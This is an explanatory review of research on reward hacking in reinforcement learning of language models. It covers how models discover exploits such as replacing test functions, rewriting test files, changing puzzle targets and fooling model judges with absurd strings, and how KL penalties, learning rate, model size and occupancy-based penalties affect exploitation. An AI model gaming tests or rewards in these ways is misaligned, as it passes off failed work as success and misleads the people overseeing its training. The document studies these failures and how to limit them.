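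Sampling noise can also make an agent miss the exploit for good. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) analyses a choice between two actions worth 1 and 0, with natural-gradient steps that use sampled actions and a fixed baseline below zero. The low baseline makes every sampled action more probable, including the one worth 0. The paper proves that, with positive probability, unlucky sampling makes the better action so rare that the agent never samples it again. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) generalises this result by defining an algorithm's committal rate, the speed at which an action's probability approaches 1 if the algorithm samples only that action. It proves that an algorithm can be certain to reach the best action only if it commits slowly to worse ones. With a flawed reward, the "best action" may be an exploit, so it would be beneficial if the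 algorithm failed to find it because it committed too early to honest behaviour.

The example also gives each response its own logit, whereas a neural network shares parameters across responses, so reinforcing one response also changes the probability of similar ones. In the LeetCode runs, correct solutions that also replaced the test function became more frequent alongside the exploits. Those solutions earned full reward because they were correct, but reinforcing them also made the model more likely to replace the function again. Learning from correct solutions may therefore have made the exploit more common, which can't happen in the three-response example.

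Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a pattern consistent with this. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a language-model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Six of eight combinations of feature and dataset led to exploitation, starting between steps 68 and 478. For each of the six, they calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers. On an instruction-following dataset, exploitation began at step 116 for particular words, which had an odds ratio of 1.09, and at step 478 for self-praise, which had a ratio of 0.53.

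Wang and colleagues call this "discoverability", but they count exploitation as starting when a gap is visible between the proxy reward and the score without the bonus. That gap appears some time after reinforcement begins, so the measure mixes discovery with reinforcement. They attribute the two combinations without exploitation to the rarity of the features, but they didn't test this explanation.

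### Frequency times acceptance

The most direct evidence on which exploit an agent learns comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using other language models as judges. Such judges sometimes accept absurd answers, including a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 such patterns.

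The untrained model almost never produced them: only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14. To study exploitation at all, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, with some of these replaced by the absurd strings. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. Three control runs started from a model fine-tuned on the same answers with none replaced. They showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even though the judge was one of the easiest to fool. Lyu and colleagues calculated each pattern's exposure before reinforcement learning:

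$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $\hat p$ is how often the starting model produces the pattern, and FPR (false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts it. If the model produces a string in 2 percent of 256 rollouts and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, for example, the exposure is about 3 rewarded exploits per step.

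Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from a model fine-tuned on these strings. The pattern that the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 and the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues prepared the model with just two patterns, choosing pairs in which the judge accepted the more frequent pattern less often than the other. The model exploited the more frequent pattern first in all six. This is a stronger test because frequency and acceptance predicted different results.

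No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Above that level, the number of steps before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. This looks more like the ordinary policy gradient than the natural gradient, under which that number grows only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity. However, the runs covered a narrow range of exposures, and several other features of the training could affect the timing.

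The threshold of 1.92 doesn't carry over to other set-ups. In the LeetCode environment, the starting exposure was at most 0.23, yet exploitation took over within 100 steps. The winning patterns in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues had at least 234 rewarded rollouts before exploitation began, which would take about 1,000 steps at a constant rate of 0.23 per step. Several differences could explain the faster growth in the LeetCode runs. Their learning rate was 70 times higher, although the two experiments also trained different sets of parameters. They also used larger groups (16 rollouts instead of 8), so a single success could get a larger advantage.

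Prompt difficulty also mattered. All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard prompts, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed flat. This fits GRPO's normalisation, which gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones. But the hard and easy prompts also came from different problem sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

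An exploit must also do better than the average response. In one run, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had won before and expected a fake system message to replace it. The judge accepted that message 30 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the model's responses overall. This lead was too small for the fake message to spread, and another pattern won.

All this evidence comes from one small model with planted patterns, so we can't infer from it how often larger models invent exploits that nobody listed in advance.

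### Qwen 3 models that hardly learned to exploit

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports the opposite problem. The group built a testbed called djinn with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker tests whether the solution really works. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

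The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and expected them to learn the exploits. They gave the models either a single attempt or several attempts with feedback, and varied the mix of exploits and the hyperparameters. The models learned the exploits very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that a checker with too few tests missed.

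The design of the testbed may explain part of the contrast with LeetCode. Replacing `run_tests()` works on every LeetCode problem, so each success makes the model more likely to use the same trick on the next one. In djinn, according to a follow-up description, each flawed checker is open to only one type of exploit. If the types are equally common, a model that tries one exploit without reading the hint will succeed on about 4 percent of problems. That is probably worse than an honest attempt, so GRPO would discourage the exploit. The model has to learn the more general habit of reading the hint and using whichever exploit fits.

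EleutherAI suspects that when Qwen 3 models learn to exploit flawed rewards, the habit doesn't generalise well. It fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI) each exploited about 35 percent of the problems. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B exploited about 25 percent and Qwen3-32B fewer than 5 percent. The two models were similarly able to find exploits, but on-policy reinforcement learning depends on how often they exploit unprompted.

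This was supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that GPT-OSS would learn faster under reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises separate experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-OSS and Olmo 3 models consistently learned to exploit programming tasks. Those experiments can't show how the two model families compare, because they use different problems and reproduce work by Anthropic that gives the model knowledge of exploits before reinforcement learning.

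A follow-up by EleutherAI gives some idea of how models first discover exploits. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on exploits and saved copies of the model along the way. At the first check, the model produced two exploits in about 10,000 attempts on types that were not in its training data. Some more complicated types appeared only much later. At the third check, 62.5 percent of 56 exploits came with reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". By the fifth, this had fallen to 16.7 percent of 192. The early exploits looked like accidents of ordinary programming, and only later ones looked deliberate. If the same is true of reinforcement learning, an agent can discover a loophole without searching for one.

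### Earlier exposure to exploits

A model's earlier training can make an exploit common enough for reinforcement learning to pick it up. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this with an arithmetic game where the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes two files, one with its solution and one with the test. It can solve the puzzle honestly, or it can cheat by changing the target or the numbers in the solution file, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, while the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

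Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO and no preparation. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test. The others got better at the puzzle. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in a version of this environment, and 25.4 percent of its rollouts were exploits by step 32, so the loophole seems easy for this model to find.

Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had stayed honest and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every example that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2 percent of the examples, fewer than 200, passed by cheating, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve the puzzle. After this fine-tuning the models still had hack rates near zero, but several of them began to exploit the flaw within 100 steps of reinforcement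 learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hack rate of 96 percent. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training for that model, its hack rate stayed near zero, so the cheating examples were responsible, not fine-tuning in general.

Exposure was not enough for every model. Llama 3.1 8B's hack rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. To see whether these smaller models needed more examples, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were exploits. In all three models tested, exploitation started latest with the 5 percent set. Llama 3.2 3B now reached a hack rate of about 80 percent with every set, while Qwen2.5-3B reached 19 percent with the 5 percent set and about 45 to 52 percent with the other two. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also used Countdown-Code, with exploits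 in 10 percent of the demonstrations, and found that reinforcement learning on the proxy quickly led to exploitation.

Earlier exposure also influenced which exploit a model learned. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found the loophole through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. After exposure to o4-mini's examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test file. Both exploits earned the same reward, so the models probably differed because they sampled different behaviours first.

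### Entropy, temperature and group size

If discovery depends on what the policy samples, settings that make it sample more widely should affect whether it finds the flaw. Yao and colleagues argue that more exploration can help a model discover better exploits instead of better solutions, but they didn't vary an exploration setting to test this.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) varied the entropy bonus in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on text versions of four gridworlds, including the boat race. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models learned the same exploits as without a bonus. At 0.1, training broke down and the models produced incoherent text. In a puzzle with a forbidden shortcut, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it.

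In these environments, the exploit is easy to find. The boat-race models discovered the two-cell loop immediately and never sampled a full lap. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure, but finding the lap might not have helped. Before any training, Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track and earned a proxy reward of 24, while GPT-5-mini ended up in the loop. The trained models earned about 22 from the loop, so GRPO would have had only a weak signal favouring laps even if some rollouts had completed them. Because the models found the exploit immediately, the experiment can't show whether an entropy bonus helps a model find a rare one.

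There seems to be no controlled test of how training temperature or group size affects whether an agent finds the flaw. Khalifa and colleagues varied temperature only when testing finished models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the puzzle in 96.3 percent of cases when it always chose the most probable token and in 85 percent at a temperature of 1, but it had discovered the exploit long before these tests. Lyu and colleagues kept the training temperature at 1 and the group size at 8, and Çağatan and Zhao used groups of 4 throughout.

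In the three-response example, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 raises the exploit's calculated frequency from 0.1 to about 0.8 percent, and a temperature of 0.7 lowers it to about 0.007 percent. In a real model, temperature affects every token, so a higher temperature also causes more mistakes partway through a response. An exploit that needs several lines of correct code may therefore not become more common.

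Group size affects both how often an agent finds exploits and how strongly training reinforces them. If a developer doubles the group size and keeps the number of prompts the same, each step has twice as many rollouts and about twice as many chances to find a rare exploit. Using 1,024 rollouts per step instead of 256 would raise the chance of seeing an attempt in the first LeetCode step from 21 to 60 percent. If the developer also halves the number of prompts, the total number of rollouts and the expected number of exploits stay the same. But under GRPO a lone exploit can then get a larger advantage, because the maximum advantage rises with group size. A test that varied group size while keeping total rollouts fixed would therefore mostly measure the effect on reinforcement.

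## How do learning rate, KL penalty and training length affect how far exploitation goes?

Once updates have begun to reinforce an exploit, a KL penalty affects how far exploitation goes by changing the policy that training is heading towards. A lower learning rate or a shorter run leaves that policy unchanged but makes training less likely to reach it.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The penalty measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy by the KL divergence,

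$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. For a single prompt, training with the penalty maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the maximum, define a policy $\pi^*$ by

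$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The reward appears in $\pi^*$ only as $r/\beta$. Multiplying every reward by $c$ therefore has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by $c$.

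In the three-response example, where the exploit starts at a probability of 0.001, the optimum looks like this:

| $\beta$ | Honest attempt | Exploit | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.002 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

A moderate KL penalty is better than a strong one because it lets the model replace wrong answers with honest attempts. But the range of good values is narrow. True reward peaks at a penalty weight of about 0.16, and at half that weight it is the same as before training.

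The refusal reward of Yao and colleagues shows how weak a typical penalty can be. The exact refusal phrase earned 6 points more than a short ordinary answer, and $\beta$ was 0.04. Under $\pi^*$, the odds of the refusal against the ordinary answer are the starting odds multiplied by

$$e^{6/0.04} = e^{150} \approx 10^{65}.$$

Comparing an exploit's KL penalty with its reward advantage leads to the same conclusion. PPO usually includes the penalty by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled response, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. With $\beta = 0.04$, a refusal whose probability rises from 0.001 to nearly 1 loses $0.04 \times \log 1000$, or about 0.28 points, of its 6-point lead. To stop it overtaking an ordinary answer that the model initially gave almost every time, $\beta$ would have to be at least 0.87.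 The penalty also doesn't slow the start of training, because its gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference.

The factor of $e^{150}$ applies to RLOO as Yao and colleagues ran it, with the penalty inside the reward, but not to GRPO. GRPO divides rewards by their spread before weighing them against the penalty, so in units of reward the penalty's weight is $\beta$ times the spread, which changes as the policy changes. Suppose there are only two kinds of response and nearly all are exploits. Most groups are then unanimous and produce no advantages. Occasionally a group of $G$ contains one response of the other kind, which gets the most negative advantage possible, $-(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$. If the average update from such groups balances the exact gradient of the penalty, the odds of the exploit have risen by a factor of about

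$$\exp\!\left(\frac{G-1}{\beta\sqrt{G}}\right) = e^{2.47/0.04} \approx e^{62}$$

for groups of eight. This is much less than $e^{150}$ and doesn't depend on the size of the reward, but the policy would still almost always use the exploit.

### How true reward rises and falls with KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

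They optimised each proxy in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy follows from $n$ alone and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in true reward fitted

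$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method.

With both best-of-n and PPO, true reward rises, peaks and falls as KL divergence grows. According to the formulas, the best-of-n peak comes at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the whole gain has disappeared, and the PPO peak comes at $1/e^2$, or about 14 percent, of it. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not from theory, and the PPO formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. But they proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

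Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so true reward peaked later and fell more slowly. Policy size mattered much less. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in true reward. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked similar, though PPO's true reward peaked somewhat higher. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two algorithms have optimised a reward. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can have a large effect.

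In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty in PPO. At every weight, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, but stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance would have given the same true reward. At a given distance, penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward, so the proxy overstated true reward by more. They saw some evidence that this result is particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings.

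If the result holds, a KL penalty and a shorter run are equivalent ways to limit how far training optimizes the proxy. Setting either one requires some measure of true reward, because the proxy keeps rising after true reward peaks.

### Direct alignment methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it produces a similar curve. DPO starts from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solves it for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. It then trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, with the loss

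$$-\log S\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that people preferred, $y_l$ is the other one and $S$ is the logistic function. The policy acts as its own reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$. They measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

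With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse before finishing their first pass through it. The PPO formula from Gao and colleagues had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. So the later experiment supports the general shape more than the distinction between the two formulas.

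IPO was the least prone to decline, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or none. The 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost immediately. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly mattered, because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models delayed the decline in their work too.

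Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward better in small models and in models with a small KL budget. They suspect that limited capacity or a small KL budget makes a model rely on simple features of the data. A strong KL penalty may therefore reduce the total amount of exploitation while making a larger share of it depend on simple features such as length.

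The decline also has a different cause than in PPO. Unlike an on-policy method, DPO trains on a fixed dataset and can raise the probability of responses that nobody has sampled or rated. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses and two contradictory preferences, one for $y_1$ over $y_2$ and one for $y_2$ over $y_1$. A policy that always gives $y_3$ has the same low loss as one that splits its probability between $y_1$ and $y_2$, even though the data contain no information about $y_3$. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

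### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a small KL divergence from the reference policy can allow a lot of exploitation if the proxy reward sometimes contains enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, which may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any average proxy reward, however high, some policy achieves it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

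Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A new policy that produces rewards above 1,000 one time in a hundred, instead of one time in a billion, would raise the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the reference policy. A policy that instead produces rewards above a million one time in 100,000 would also raise the average by at least 10, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If these rewards come from errors in the proxy, true reward hardly changes, because nearly all responses are the same as before. If the chance of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, raising the average by 10 in this way would require a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

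If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty towards zero makes true reward grow without bound, provided it has no upper limit. That seems to contradict the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the results differ because errors in real reward models are not independent of quality, since responses that the proxy overrates tend to have features that people dislike.

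They give an example in which optimization fails only because the proxy's error depends on the true reward. True reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one unit from the average, and for the rest it has random, light-tailed errors that average zero. Selecting for ever higher proxy reward still leads back to average responses, because a mediocre response with a large error becomes more likely than a response whose true reward is that high.

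To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The models' scores mostly looked light-tailed. The team also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. If a policy used the best of these sequences in 1 percent of its responses, its KL divergence from the original chat model would be about 13, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

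Like the hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues, this theorem concerns which policies exist, not which ones training produces. A training run would almost never sample a one-in-a-billion response. Kwa and colleagues themselves expect that training with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to end with a large KL divergence than with one close to zero.

Bounding the reward, as Fu and colleagues do with logistic shaping, rules out the problem. But if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, bounding the proxy introduces a new flaw. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

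### Model size, action resolution and sudden transitions

The curves for reward models are smooth, so a developer who tracks true reward can see the decline coming. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that developers can't always see it coming. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of COVID restrictions, a blood glucose simulator and the Atari game Riverraid. They then varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

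For five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. One sudden drop occurred in traffic control, where the agent drives one of the cars joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped on the slip road and never merged. The many cars on the motorway then kept their speed, which raised the average, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

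A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen proxy and true reward agree. Pan and colleagues report that the two were strongly correlated in most cases that ended in exploitation. Even in a simple model, smooth changes in a setting can produce abrupt changes in behaviour. In the earlier table, the exploit's probability rises from 0.04 to 0.998 as $\beta$ falls from 0.16 to 0.04, because the odds depend exponentially on $1/\beta$. That dependence doesn't explain the transitions in traffic control, where the agents had no KL penalty. Larger networks may be able to represent, or find, a strategy that smaller ones can't.

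Three other experiments varied a setting while keeping the proxy fixed:

- In Riverraid, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Training for longer first raised both rewards and then raised the proxy while lowering the true reward.
- In traffic control, Pan and colleagues rounded the car's acceleration to multiples of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.
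- In the COVID model, more frequent testing gave the agent better information. The proxy reward showed no clear trend, and true reward fell slightly.

The Riverraid result is the most relevant to training length, and it has the same shape as the curves of Gao and colleagues. Yet Pan and colleagues don't list this proxy among the five where true reward dropped, probably because that list is based on changes in network size. A proxy can therefore look safe when a developer varies one setting but fail when they vary another.

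### Penalising where the policy goes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested alternatives to the usual KL penalty in three of these environments. They note that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under familiar behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a good measure of traffic flow as long as cars drive roughly as people do. They therefore call a proxy correlated if it has a positive correlation $\kappa$ with the true reward in the situations that some base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy's, a stricter condition than falling below an earlier peak.

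The usual KL penalty compares a policy's choice of actions with the base policy's, state by state. An occupancy penalty instead compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. In a glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty reflects that difference. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

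The penalty also replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the two occupancy measures. It contains the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it punishes rare behaviour much more heavily. Suppose an exploit rises to a probability of 0.5. If it started at one in a thousand, the KL divergence is 2.8 and the square root of the chi-squared divergence is 16. If it started at one in a million, the KL divergence only rises to 6.2, while the other figure reaches 500.

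Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the policy's improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

provided the policy never does anything that the base policy never does. If the right-hand side is positive, true reward must have improved, even though nobody has measured it. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind in general.

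They used PPO to train policies on the proxy reward in these environments, in the tomato gridworld, and in a language-model task where a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one was the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
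|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

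Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below the base policy, and any of the penalties prevented most of that damage. In the glucose simulator, penalizing changes in occupancy instead of actions accounted for nearly all the difference between penalties, while replacing KL with chi-squared added little. In the tomato gridworld, making both changes together mattered most. On the language-model task, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), so this result is not a strong reason to abandon the KL penalty for chatbots.

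Preventing exploitation is easier than learning the task. In the pandemic simulator, the chi-squared penalty on occupancy closed only 11 percent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with about 85 percent in the traffic and glucose environments. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the best penalty weight, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do. The method also needs a sensible base policy. For cases without one, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences to correct the proxy itself.

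Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the same definition of a proxy but maximise the worst case over every reward that has correlation $\kappa$ with it. They solve for that worst case exactly. With the proxy scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, their objective is

$$\kappa\, \Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

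The penalty's weight relative to the proxy reward is $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}/\kappa$ in the newer method and $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ in the earlier one. At a correlation of $\kappa = 0.9$, the two weights are close (0.48 and 0.44). At $\kappa = 0.4$ they are 2.29 and 0.92, so the newer method applies a much stronger penalty when the proxy is poor.

In tests on the same five kinds of task, it had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, as one would expect from a method that optimises the worst case, and it stayed competitive on the true reward. A change to the training procedure also helped. Both methods estimate the chi-squared divergence with a second network, called a discriminator, that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The original implementation updated this network only a few times per round, which made its estimates inaccurate, and the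 policy still visited some states that the base policy never reached. Training the discriminator more reduced those visits and improved the worst case without any change to the objective. So a penalty with a sound theoretical guarantee can still fail to prevent exploitation if the algorithm estimates it badly.

### Learning rate, batch size and clipping range

No published experiment seems to have varied the learning rate, batch size or clipping range alone and measured the effect on exploitation. Researchers have trained models on the LeetCode loophole at learning rates of $7 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1.75 \times 10^{-5}$, but in separate projects rather than a controlled comparison. The mathematics gives some idea of what to expect.

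When steps are small and noise is low, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps takes the policy along nearly the same path, so learning rate and training length act as one setting. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, $d$, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If true reward peaks at step 1,000, doubling the learning rate should move the peak to about step 500 without changing its height much. A team comparing the two rates at step 700 would see true reward falling at the higher rate and still rising at the lower one, and might conclude that the lower rate was safer. Comparing the runs at equal proxy reward would be a fairer test.

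The equivalence no longer holds at high learning rates, where the policy can converge too early on whatever it happened to sample, or training can collapse.

The effect of batch size depends on whether the experimenter fixes the total number of rollouts or the number of updates. At the untrained model's rate, 25,600 rollouts in the LeetCode environment contain about 23 attempts at the exploit, whether the experimenter divides them into 100 batches of 256 or 25 batches of 1,024. But the larger batches allow only a quarter as many updates, so at the same learning rate the policy moves less and probably exploits less. If the experimenter fixes the number of updates instead, the larger batches contain four times as many attempts and give a less noisy gradient, which would probably make exploitation more reliable.

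Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, so its range matters only when the algorithm takes several steps on the same batch. A tighter range then slows the learning of both exploits and honest behaviour. Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's built-in restraint on moving away from recent policies seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty for moving away from the original policy, but they didn't know why.

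## Does the algorithm optimise the objective its designers wrote down?

A learning algorithm's update can increase something other than the proxy reward. A model can then behave badly even though its reward is sound, and a better reward wouldn't help. Accounts of reward exploitation usually assume that the algorithm does increase the proxy, and that trouble starts because the proxy differs from what the designers want. The term "objective mismatch" covers both a flawed reward and a biased update.

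### Between the designers' aim and the reward

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, use the term for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model on people's preferences, train the policy on the reward model's scores, and then evaluate the policy with benchmarks, human raters or another language model. Each stage has its own measure of success, and Lambert and Calandra describe three links at which developers wrongly assume that the measures agree:

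- Reward-model training and policy training. A reward model that makes training run smoothly isn't necessarily one that tracks quality. Developers often spend extra computing power looking for stable runs in which the reward keeps rising, which makes a mismatch more likely.
- Reward-model training and evaluation. Developers judge a reward model by how often it agrees with held-out human preferences, and agreement usually peaks at 60 to 75 percent. This figure doesn't show whether a policy trained on the scores will be good at its eventual use.
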